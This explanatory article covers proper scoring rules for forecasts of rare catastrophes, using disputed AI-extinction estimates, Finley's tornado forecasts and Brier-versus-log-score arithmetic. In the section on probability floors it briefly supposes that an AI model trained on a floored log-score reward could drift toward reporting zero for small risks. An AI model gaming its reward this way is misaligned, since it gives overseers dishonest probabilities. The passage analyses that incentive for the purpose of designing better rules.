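# Scoring and training forecasters of rare catastrophes, AI risk included

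## What is a scoring rule, and why are rare catastrophes hard to score?

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by combining the forecast probability and the actual outcome into a number. Scoring rules began in meteorology. Economists, AI developers and forecasting tournaments now use them too. The scores help people decide which forecasters to trust and pay, and help developers decide which of an AI forecaster's outputs to make more likely through training. Scoring rules work well for frequent events, such as rain, but much less well for rare catastrophes. Some of the most disputed forecasts of 2026 concern such a catastrophe. They estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity, or all of it, and published figures run from well under 1% to far above 10%.

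### The dispute over extinction probabilities

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post on X that accused the leading AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Prominent people had been giving such estimates for years. Axios lists the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, Elon Musk at up to 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites views at both extremes, from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's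 view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

Much lower estimates appeared in the same week, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments and expert panels, launched a dashboard on which four leading AI models estimate catastrophic risks. In the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the models' median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe is 0.47% by the end of 2030 and 6% by the end of 2050. The institute's panel of human experts had given 0.3% and 2%.

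Some of this spread comes from people answering different questions. The institute counts an event as a catastrophe if it kills at least 10% of the world's population, about 800 million people, while Hubinger was talking about everyone dying. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of 272 experts, used a far lower threshold for a catastrophic outcome, something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing one between 2025 and 2030. Amodei's 25% was for things going very badly, but the institute's launch post reports it as a 25% chance of extinction. Forecasts still differ when the definition is fixed. The four AI models on the dashboard, asked the same question about 2050, ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

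It is hard to know whose estimate to believe. Hinton told CNN, as Scribner reports, that anybody who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, calls them hunches with a percent sign. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety precisely because he did not know how worried he ought to be. A forecaster can support an estimate with evidence from similar past events or with a well-tested theory, but Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that neither is available for extinction by AI. That leaves the forecaster's track record, and comparing track records requires a way to score them.

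### Brier scores, log scores and honest reports

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. The next evening, someone checks whether it rained and settles the question as yes or no, which forecasters call resolution. The forecast then gets a score.

The most familiar formula is the Brier score: the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. If it rains, the 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. The main alternative is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Here higher is better, and zero is perfect. Rain gives ln 0.7, or about −0.36, and a dry day gives ln 0.3, or about −1.20. (Conventions vary. Many authors flip the sign of the log score, and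 Glenn Brier's original formula added up the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so that it ran from 0 to 2.)

Brier, who worked for the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that a forecaster who knows the grading system may start "hedging" or "playing the system", and so predict something other than what he expects. A proper scoring rule removes this temptation because a forecaster expects the best score from reporting their true belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

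The Brier score passes this test, and a few lines of algebra show why. Call the forecaster's true belief p and the reported probability q. With probability p the event happens and the score is (1 − q)²; with probability 1 − p it does not, and the score is q². The expected score is therefore

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first term on the right does not depend on the report. The second is never negative and is zero only when q = p. A forecaster who reports a probability above or below p therefore has an expected loss from misreporting of (q − p)². This loss differs from one scoring rule to another. The log score is also strictly proper, because its expected value peaks at q = p, the only point where its slope, p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), is zero.

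Now try something that looks just as reasonable, the plain distance between forecast and outcome. The expected absolute error is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q, which equals p + q(1 − 2p). This is a straight line in q, so the best report always sits at one end or the other. As the teaching notes of Shalizi (2026), *Proper Scoring Rules*, set out, the forecaster should say 100% whenever the belief is above one half and 0% whenever it is below. A forecaster who really believes in a 70% chance of rain would face these expected scores:

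| Reported chance of rain | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected log score (higher is better) | Expected absolute error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.61 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −0.76 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.30 |

The flaw in absolute error is especially bad for rare events. Forecasters who thought a disaster had a 1% chance, or a 30% chance, would minimize their expected error by reporting zero.

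The base rate is how often events of a given kind happen, and it sets the benchmark for a forecaster without skill. Brier's paper gives an example of ten forecasts in which it rained three times. Someone who could not tell one day from another would have done best to say 30% every time, for an average of 0.21 in the modern form of the score. The actual forecasts did better, averaging about 0.10, so they contained information about which days would be wet.

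Forecasts are calibrated when events happen as often as the stated probabilities imply, such as when it snows on 90% of the days given a 90% chance of snow. Calibrated forecasts can still be unhelpful. Someone who says 30% every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Brier made the same point when he wrote that the most useful forecasts are generally those near 0 or 100%. A proper scoring rule accounts for both calibration and usefulness, so it is a better single measure than calibration alone.

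Every strictly proper rule ranks a forecaster who knows the true probabilities first in the long run. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), a review of the field, stresses that different proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Since all real forecasters are imperfect, choosing among proper rules also means deciding which mistakes count most.

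### Finley's tornadoes

The trouble with rare events came to light long before Brier. In the spring of 1884 Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps ran an experiment in tornado forecasting. Twice a day he judged, for each of 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, whether conditions were favourable or unfavourable for tornadoes. He then published the percentage of forecasts that had come out right. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March, April and May:

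| | Tornado occurred | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6% of the time. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that this figure involved a "serious fallacy". A person who predicted "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time.

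Yet Finley could clearly predict tornadoes better than chance. Tornadoes followed 28% of his warnings, against a base rate of 1.8%, and his warnings covered slightly more than half of the tornadoes that occurred. Percentage correct was the wrong measure because it gives a correct "no" on a quiet day as much credit as a correct "yes". Gilbert, the philosopher C. S. Peirce and the mathematician M. H. Doolittle each soon proposed a replacement. All three formulas were sensible, but they gave the same forecasts very different scores of 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142 respectively, on scales where 1 is perfect.

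A rough calculation from Murphy's table suggests that a proper scoring rule would have ranked Finley above someone who always forecast no tornado, provided that Finley had stated probabilities. If he had said 28% wherever he forecast a tornado and 0.85% everywhere else, his average Brier score would have been 0.0153. Those percentages are the frequencies in the table itself, so hindsight improves his score a little. Always saying 0% would have scored 0.0182, and always giving the base rate of 1.8% would have scored 0.0179. Only 0.0003 separates those last two scores, although one forecaster held tornadoes to be impossible and the other knew exactly how common they are.

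### Why catastrophes are harder still

That small gap illustrates the first of three difficulties with scoring rare catastrophes, which is that errors among tiny probabilities change most scores very little. Suppose one forecaster gives a disaster a 1% chance and another gives it one in a million. Their forecasts differ by a factor of ten thousand, but if the disaster does not happen, their Brier scores differ by only 0.0001. On an everyday question that resolves yes, the difference between saying 60% and saying 70% is 0.07, which is seven hundred times as much. Everyday questions therefore determine who ranks highest. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the forecaster with the better overall record may still overstate rare risks by orders of magnitude without anyone noticing. Understating a rare risk can be ruinous under the log score, because a forecast of 0% for something that then happens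 scores minus infinity.

Rare catastrophes also provide few events to score. Finley had 51 tornadoes to learn from in a single spring. With a hundred unrelated disasters that each have a true probability of one in a thousand, there is a 90% chance that none occurs. A forecaster who gave 0% for every one would then get a perfect score and beat a forecaster who gave the correct 0.1%. One way around the shortage is to study smaller events of the same type. Astronomers, for example, have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees a similar advantage in the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard, which also covers AI harms as small as a thousand deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think the asteroid method does not work for AI, because asteroids are a purely physical system, while the unknowns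 about AI lie in technology and in how people govern it. They also doubt that forecasting skill transfers between subjects. A brilliant record on elections, for example, would not make anyone believe a forecaster who predicted that aliens would land within the year.

Some questions cannot be resolved in a useful way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research did much to make forecasting measurable, dealt with vague experts by tying their forecasts to something objective, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting does not work well when the forecast is about the death of all humans. Nobody would be alive to score a question about extinction by 2100 if the answer were "yes", so scoring can reward forecasters who gave extinction a low probability but never those who gave it a high one. Lowering the threshold to the death of 10% of humanity would leave survivors to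 settle the question, but anyone choosing between forecasters in 2026 would still have to wait decades for the answer to a question about 2050 or 2100.

### Who gets scored today

People meet scoring rules mostly in forecasting tournaments. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, while its rival Metaculus uses the log score. Organisers often recruit superforecasters, people chosen for their accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters and subject experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The typical AI expert there gave extinction by AI a probability about eight times as high as the typical superforecaster did.

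Traders on prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Their profit or loss is a blunter score. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes how these markets grew from an obscure hobby into a multi-billion-dollar industry, and how AI systems now trade on them. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months.

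AI models compete in the tournaments too. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows the leaderboard of an August 2026 Metaculus contest, with a bot first, a human second and bots in half of the top ten places. On ForecastBench, a standing test of forecasting ability, an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute cites that result as a reason to take its dashboard seriously.

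Developers can use a score to train a model as well as to grade it. One way is to adjust the model until its average score on past data is as good as possible. When the rule is the log score, this is maximum likelihood, the most common method in statistics for estimating probabilities. Another way is to use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with higher reward more likely. A human forecaster may ignore a badly chosen rule and report an honest belief, but training a model on that rule can change the probabilities it produces.

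It is uncertain how far AI forecasters' new skill extends. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, and that researchers now need to find out how their performance declines on other kinds. In one of his examples, from the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI then did so. This result alone proves little, since one in twenty events with a well-judged 5% chance should happen. Alexander counts it as a failure because the best forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress year after year.

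## How differently do the Brier and log scores treat a small probability?

The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, but they differ in how much a forecaster loses by reporting a probability other than the one they believe. The formulas for this loss also give the loss from an honest mistake if the true probability replaces the believed one.

### The cost of saying 0.1% instead of 1%

Call the belief p and the report q, as before. Under the Brier score, the expected loss from misreporting is the squared distance between them:

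(p − q)².

Under the log score, a forecaster who reports q expects p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), while an honest one expects p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Higher is better here, so the expected loss is the honest figure minus the other:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise.

Now take a forecaster who believes 1% and reports 0.1%. If the disaster does not happen, the lower report does slightly better. It gets a Brier score of 0.000001 instead of 0.0001, and a log score of −0.001 instead of −0.010. If the disaster does happen, the lower report does worse, with a Brier score of 0.998 against 0.980 and a log score of −6.91 against −4.61. Weighting the two cases by 99% and 1% gives an expected loss of about 0.00008 under the Brier score and 0.014 under the log score. The same arithmetic for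 other reports gives this table:

| Report, when the belief is 1% | Expected loss, Brier score | Expected loss, log score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |

The two columns are in different units, so 0.014 is not 170 times as bad as 0.00008. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point out in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* that multiplying a proper score by a constant changes neither its incentives nor its rankings. It is fairer to compare each loss with the loss from an everyday error under the same rule. Someone who believes in a 70% chance of rain but reports 60% expects to lose 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.022 under the log score. That is about 120 times the loss from reporting a 1% chance of disaster as 0.1% under the Brier score,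 but only about one and a half times under the log score.

The Brier column also levels off. The expected loss from understating a 1% belief never exceeds 0.0001, and lowering the forecast from 0.1% to zero adds only 0.00002. Under the log score, each further tenfold cut in the forecast adds roughly another 0.02, without limit.

### Absolute errors and ratios

The Brier loss depends only on the distance between belief and report. The log loss depends largely on their ratio. When both probabilities are small, and k stands for q/p, the log loss is approximately

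p(k − 1 − ln k).

Understating a small probability p tenfold therefore adds about 1.4p to the expected log loss and 0.81p² to the expected Brier loss. If the event is ten times rarer, the same tenfold error adds a tenth as much log loss and a hundredth as much Brier loss. For a belief of one in a million, the added log loss is about 0.0000014 and the added Brier loss is less than a trillionth. Both scores therefore penalize the same tenfold error less when the event is rarer, but the penalty shrinks far more slowly under the log score.

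MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the same contrast for small errors. The expected loss is half the squared error multiplied by a factor that MacKay calls the penalty. For the Brier score this factor is 2 everywhere, while for the log score it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 4 at a probability of one half and about 101 at 1%. (A weight function makes the same comparison for any proper scoring rule.)

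The two rules also differ in how they treat the direction of an error. Machete (2012), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that the Brier score penalises overstating and understating a probability by the same amount equally, whereas the log score favours the forecast that expresses more uncertainty. If the true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% have the same expected Brier score, but under the log score the 1.9% forecast loses about a fifth as much. The log score still penalises exaggeration, and in the table a forecast ten times too high loses five times as much as one ten times too low.

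In *The problem with the Brier score* (2004), Stephen Jewson, who worked at the catastrophe-modelling firm RMS, thought the score should be abandoned because it treats small probabilities badly. He considers an event with a true probability of 1 in 1,000 and two forecasts, zero and 1 in 400. The forecast of zero has the better expected Brier score, even though it calls a possible event impossible. Jewson regards 1 in 400 as a reasonably good attempt and zero as a failure, and warns that using the Brier score to tune forecasts will "over-encourage prediction of very small or zero probabilities".

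For an event with true probability p, the expected Brier score depends only on how far the forecast is from p. A forecast of zero is off by p, so it beats any forecast above 2p. Serafini and colleagues illustrate this with a true probability of 0.1%, comparable to what seismologists estimated for a sizeable earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there in 2009. At that probability, a forecaster who ruled out an earthquake would have a better expected Brier score than one who gave it 0.25%.

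Jewson concedes that the argument is intuitive, not a mathematical proof, since strictly proper rules can rank imperfect forecasts differently. Serafini and colleagues suggest the log score for an alarm system, where overconfidence may put lives at risk, but accept the Brier score for tasks where overconfidence is less dangerous.

When a tournament mixes rare and common events, the Brier score can reward skill on the common ones more. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the coin-flip questions averages a Brier score of 0.125. That forecaster loses to one who has no skill on the rare events but cuts the Brier score on the coin-flip questions from 0.25 to 0.15, for a lower average of about 0.10.

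Switching to the log score narrows that gap but doesn't reverse it. Suppose the second forecaster earned the 0.15 with calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%. The average log scores would be about −0.347 for the perfect forecaster of rare events and −0.338 for the other. Events with a 5% base rate have less uncertainty to remove than coin flips. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends reporting the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, because each reflects different aspects of performance.

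### Is an infinite penalty fair?

If a forecaster gives an event a 0% chance and it happens, that forecast gets a log score of minus infinity, and no number of later successes can raise the forecaster's average above that. Researchers have argued for decades about whether this is a defect.

Some objections concern what it means for a report to be close to a belief. *QSL Comparison* (Bickel, 2007) recounts that Daniel Friedman wanted scoring rules to encourage reports near the forecaster's belief, as measured by an actual distance. Friedman proved that the Brier score does this and conjectured that the log score does not under any distance. Robert Nau replied that this requirement is hard to justify.

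The economist Reinhard Selten made a related case against the log score in 1998. He wanted the expected loss from reporting q when the truth is p to equal the expected loss from reporting p when the truth is q. The Brier score meets this condition, since (p − q)² equals (q − p)². Under the log score, a forecaster who says zero when the true probability is one in a billion has an infinite expected loss, while one who says one in a billion when the event is impossible has an expected loss of about one billionth. Selten thought that a rule that gives an infinite loss for such a tiny difference is far too sensitive to small probabilities.

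Defenders of the log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, often start from betting. JWGFVR's *The Logarithmic Scoring Rule a.k.a. "ignorance"*, a page on forecast verification, calls the score in a sense a practical version of Immanuel Kant's idea of measuring belief by bets. A gambler who divides all their money among the possible outcomes, in proportion to the probabilities they assign, keeps only the payout from the stake on what happens. Over a series of such bets, the logarithm of the gambler's wealth rises and falls with their log score. A gambler who staked nothing on the actual outcome loses everything and cannot bet again. MacKay uses this bankruptcy to argue that the log score's infinite penalty is sometimes accurate. Jewson thinks forecasts of 0% and 100% deserve the worst possible score because nobody can be completely certain.

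Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, derives the log score as the only measure that is strictly proper, additive and local. Additive means that scores for separate events add up consistently, and local means that the score depends only on the probability given to what happened.

How much this proves for a yes-or-no catastrophe question depends on which requirement is used. Locality doesn't exclude any scoring rule there, because the probability of "no" is always one minus the probability of "yes", but additivity still matters. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that someone builds a dangerous technology and a 2% chance that the technology, if built, causes a catastrophe, which makes 1% overall. If the catastrophe happens, the log scores for the two steps are −0.69 and −3.91, which add up to −4.61, the same as the log score for the single 1% forecast. The two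 Brier scores add up to 1.21, but the single forecast scores 0.98. A tournament organiser using the Brier score can therefore change a forecaster's total just by splitting a question into steps.

The log score is also useful for deciding which experts to believe because, as Bickel notes, it is the only rule consistent with using Bayes factors to update the weight given to each expert. A Bayes factor is the ratio of the probabilities that two experts gave to what happened. If one expert said 1% and another said 0.1%, the evidence favours the first by a factor of ten if the disaster occurs, but favours the second by a factor of only 1.009 if it does not. If an expert said 0% and the disaster occurs, the log score's penalty is infinite because the forecast has been completely refuted.

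The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 that would kill 800 million people. Its human experts put the chance at 2%, and four AI models gave a median of 6%. If the catastrophe happens, forecasts of 2%, 6% and 0% would get Brier scores of 0.96, 0.88 and 1.00, so a forecaster who had said 0% would do barely worse than the experts. The log scores would be −3.91, −2.81 and minus infinity. The log score's defenders have the stronger case here, because the difference between 0% and 2% could change what a government does.

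Selten's complaint is stronger at smaller probabilities. If two other forecasters had given the catastrophe one in a million and one in a billion, their log scores would differ by 6.9, about the total penalty for answering 50% on ten questions. Yet it is hard to imagine what evidence available beforehand could have favored one of those forecasts over the other. Serafini and colleagues note a similar problem in earthquake forecasting, where a few unlikely events can dominate comparisons that use likelihoods.

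People also enter zero without meaning that an event is impossible. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which used the Brier score to study human forecasters, notes that forecasts of exactly 0 and 1 were "not uncommon" in its data and that a log score would require adjusting them. Some of those zeros were probably rounded. The log score's infinite penalty suits a literal claim of impossibility, but it measures overall skill poorly if one careless zero outweighs a thousand good forecasts. The penalty has no practical force on a question about human extinction, because nobody would be left to apply it.

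*A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models* (Guan, 2021), a medical statistics paper, draws on Benedetti to make a more modest defence of the log score: it discourages extreme probabilities for very rare events. Discouraging them requires a heavy penalty, but not necessarily an infinite one.

### Floors and clipping

The usual fix is to set a floor on the probabilities used in the calculation. Experimenters who pay participants by log score need one because they cannot collect an infinite penalty. The blog Decision Science News reports that in a 1971 experiment, the decision theorist Robert Winkler treated any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% when imposing the penalty. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets the same floor for log-score rewards in a system that trains AI models to forecast news events. With this floor, the worst possible score is ln 0.001, or about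 −6.91.

This kind of floor applies only to the probability given to the outcome that happened. If the event occurs, a forecast of 0% scores no worse than one of 0.1%, but if it does not occur, the 0% forecast still earns a perfect score. Forecasters can therefore improve their expected score by misreporting small probabilities, as Ye and colleagues prove for beliefs below the floor. For such a belief, an honest report and a report of zero get the same score if the event happens, and zero does better if it does not, so the forecaster should always report zero.

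The problem reaches somewhat above the floor too, as a short calculation shows. Call the floor f. A forecaster who believes p and reports zero scores ln f if the event happens and 0 otherwise, for an expected score of p ln f. An honest report above the floor has an expected score of p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). Zero is therefore the better report whenever

p ln(p/f) < −(1 − p) ln(1 − p).

For small p, the right-hand side is almost exactly p. Dividing both sides by p gives ln(p/f) < 1, or p < e × f, where e is about 2.718. With a floor of 0.1%, a forecaster who believes the probability is below about 0.27% can expect a better score from reporting zero than from reporting that belief.

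For example, a forecaster who believes 0.2% expects a log score of −0.0138 from reporting zero and −0.0144 from reporting 0.2%. At 0.3%, the probability that the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, the honest report scores slightly better than zero. Few people would lie for a gain of 0.0006, but an AI model trained on such a reward might drift towards reporting zero. Ye and colleagues avoided the issue in their main experiments by using the Brier score, which needs no floor, and used the log score only in a side comparison.

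A much lower floor makes the incentive problem negligible. *RCProb* (2026), a paper on extracting readable rules from machine-learning models, uses 10⁻¹⁵, so the problem affects only beliefs below about three in a quadrillion. But the penalty for forecasting zero for an event that then happens rises from 6.9 to 34.5. Over 100 questions, one such mistake lowers the average log score by 0.07 with the higher floor and by 0.35 with the lower one. There is no theoretical basis for choosing one floor over another, so who ranks first can depend on an arbitrary choice. *RCProb* also reports the Brier score, partly because it does not depend on the floor.

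Clipping forecasts at both ends repairs the incentive in a different way. With limits of 0.1% and 99.9%, a report of zero counts as 0.1%, so it no longer earns a perfect score when nothing happens. A forecaster who believes 1% and says zero now has an expected loss of 0.014, the same as for saying 0.1%. For beliefs between the limits, an honest report is still the single best one. For a belief below 0.1%, an honest report only ties for best with every other report from zero to 0.1%, so the clipped rule is proper but no longer strictly proper. It also gives no credit for distinguishing a disaster with a one in two thousand chance from one with a one in two million chance.

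Among forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, so a forecast of zero can never produce an infinite penalty there. Metaculus uses log scores, and its *Scores FAQ* gives the plain log formula, which allows an infinite penalty. The scores that users see compare their log score with a flat baseline or with other forecasters. Metaculus says it uses log scores because they are better suited to predicting consequential tail events, which is one of its key goals.

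A platform can prevent infinite scores by limiting the probabilities users may enter, which has the same effect on scores as clipping at both ends. The minimum must be below the probabilities in dispute. If it were 1%, the institute's experts, who put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%, and the AI models, which put it at 0.47%, would have to enter the same forecast as someone who thought the catastrophe impossible.

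## Can a scoring rule be designed for rare, costly events?

The Brier and log scores are two of infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, so a tournament organiser who dislikes both can design another. The new rule can penalise forecasters for the bad decisions their forecasts would have caused, and the organiser chooses how much weight each decision gets.

### From one decision to a scoring rule

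Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner 1 unit of money, and a barrier that prevents all the damage costs c, a fraction of that. If the chance of a flood is q, the expected cost of going without the barrier is q, so the homeowner should buy the barrier when q is greater than c. For example, a barrier that costs a hundredth of the damage is worth buying when the chance of a flood is above 1%. The number c is the homeowner's decision threshold.

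After the flood season, we can work out how much the forecast cost the homeowner compared with perfect foresight. If a flood came and the forecast was c or lower, they lost 1 instead of paying c, so the forecast cost them 1 − c. If no flood came and the forecast was above c, they wasted c. Otherwise the forecast cost them nothing.

This cost is already a proper scoring rule, because an honest report leads to the decision the forecaster thinks best. It isn't strictly proper, because different forecasts can get the same score. With a threshold of 1%, for example, forecasts of 2% and 90% lead to the same purchase.

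Many people with different thresholds may use the same forecast. Let w(t) be the weight given to threshold t, and add up the costs over all thresholds. If the event happens, a forecast of q has failed everyone with a threshold above q, for a total loss of

∫ (1 − t) w(t) dt, from t = q to 1.

If it does not happen, the forecast has misled everyone with a threshold below q, for a total loss of

∫ t w(t) dt, from t = 0 to q.

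The weight function w determines the scoring rule. If w is positive everywhere, the rule is strictly proper, because any misreport leads to the wrong decision at some thresholds, and those thresholds have positive weight.

A constant weight of 2 turns these integrals into (1 − q)² and q², the Brier score, which therefore weights all thresholds equally. A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)) turns them into −ln q and −ln(1 − q), the log score with its sign flipped so that lower is better.

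Conversely, every smooth proper scoring rule for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of this kind. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, credit the result to Shuford, Albert and Massengill in 1966, Leonard Savage in 1971 and, in its most general form, Mark Schervish in 1989. Savage's version starts from a convex curve instead of decisions. The curve t² produces the Brier score, and t ln t + (1 − t) ln(1 − t) produces the log score (*Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, 2023). The weight function is the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends. It is 2 for the Brier score and 1/(t(1 − t)) for the log score.

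### Which thresholds matter for a catastrophe

A forecaster who believes p but reports q causes wrong decisions only at thresholds between the two. At each such threshold t, the wrong decision has an expected cost equal to the distance between p and t. The expected loss from misreporting is therefore

∫ |p − t| w(t) dt, over the thresholds between p and q.

The Brier score barely penalizes a forecaster who believes 1% but reports 0.1%, because the thresholds between those numbers have only 0.9% of its total weight and wrong decisions there cause small losses. The log score's weight grows as the threshold shrinks, reaching about 10,000 at a threshold of 1 in 10,000.

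Levinstein (2017), in *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility*, interprets the weight at a threshold as the chance of facing a decision at that threshold, multiplied by the stakes. The Brier score then suits someone who expects to be offered a bet of fixed size, with every price equally likely.

Decisions about disasters rarely look like that. Suppose several safeguards cost the same but prevent disasters of different sizes. A threshold of 1% means the disaster would cost 100 times as much as the safeguard, and a threshold of 1 in 10,000 means 10,000 times as much. The stakes are therefore proportional to 1/t, where t is the threshold. If all thresholds are equally likely, the weight should also be proportional to 1/t, which is almost exactly the log score's weight when t is near zero.

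However, the weight need not keep growing as the probability approaches zero. Levinstein gives the example of a house fire. A homeowner who puts the chance at 1% will pay much more for insurance than one who puts it at 0.01%, so the log score fits well in that range. But whether the chance is one in a million or one in ten million makes almost no practical difference. For a disaster that could kill millions of people, the weight might need to keep growing at much lower probabilities.

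If a protective measure is worth taking at a risk of 1 in 10,000, the scoring rule needs to put substantial weight on thresholds near that risk. The Brier score puts only a thousandth of its total weight on all the thresholds below 1 in 1,000 combined.

### A rule for a 1-in-10,000 risk

Suppose an agency can spend $100 million on a safeguard against a $1 trillion disaster. The safeguard is worth buying if the disaster's probability is above a threshold of 1 in 10,000. Both dollar figures are estimates, so it would be unwise to put all the scoring rule's extra weight on that exact threshold. Buja and colleagues suggest concentrating the weight on the range of thresholds that the true costs might imply.

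The agency could keep the Brier score's weight of 2 at every threshold and add 2,000 at those below 0.1%. The extra weight totals 2, as much as the entire Brier score. On its own, the added rule is proper but not strictly proper, because it scores all forecasts above 0.1% the same. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026) confirms that adding a proper rule to a strictly proper one gives a strictly proper rule, so forecasters still get their best expected score only by reporting the probability they believe.

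Under the new rule, a forecast of zero loses about 3.0 if the disaster happens, a forecast of 0.01% loses 2.8, and a forecast of 0.1% loses 1.0. If it doesn't happen, the same forecasts lose 0, 0.00001 and 0.001. The table below gives the expected loss from misreporting a belief of 0.1%. To make the rules comparable, each figure is a percentage of the loss from reporting a 70% chance of rain as 60% under the same rule.

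| Report, when the belief is 0.1% | Brier score | Log score | Agency's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 31% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 6.5% | 8% |
| 0% | 0.01% | infinite | 10% |

Relative to everyday errors, the agency's rule penalises a tenfold understatement about as heavily as the log score does, but it has no infinite penalty for a forecast of zero. It hardly penalises an overstatement of 1%, because the agency would buy the safeguard either way. If the agency also had to choose between more expensive safeguards, its rule would need extra weight at higher thresholds.

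### The beta family

Buja and colleagues also proposed a ready-made set of weight functions with two adjustable parameters, called the beta family:

w(t) = t^(α − 1) (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Setting both α and β to 1 gives a constant weight, which produces the Brier score up to a factor of 2. Setting both to 0 gives the log score. As the two increase together, the weight concentrates around one half, and in the limit the score depends only on whether the forecast was on the right side of 50%. If they are positive but unequal, the weight shifts towards 0 or 1, and its mean is α/(α + β). *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this family to score the confidence of AI agents and treats α and β as choices about the costs of different errors.

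An organiser could centre the weight on 1 in 10,000 by choosing α = 1 and β = 9,999. But the weight would then be practically zero from 1% upward, so forecasts of 1% and 90% would get almost identical scores. The rule would be strictly proper in theory but useless for most questions. The agency's rule avoids this by keeping the Brier score's weight at every probability.

### Different rules, different rankings

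Researchers long thought that the choice among proper rules made little difference in practice. Merkle and Steyvers (2013), in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, tested this with forecasts of world events that members of the public made on a website. They used several rules from the beta family to rank ten people who had all answered the same 21 yes-or-no questions.

The rankings by Brier score and log score had a correlation of 0.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. One forecaster came third by Brier score but last by log score, after making extreme forecasts that turned out wrong. Another came sixth by Brier score but first under a rule with α = 9 and β = 3, which emphasises high probabilities. With only ten forecasters and 21 questions, a few bad forecasts can move someone several places.

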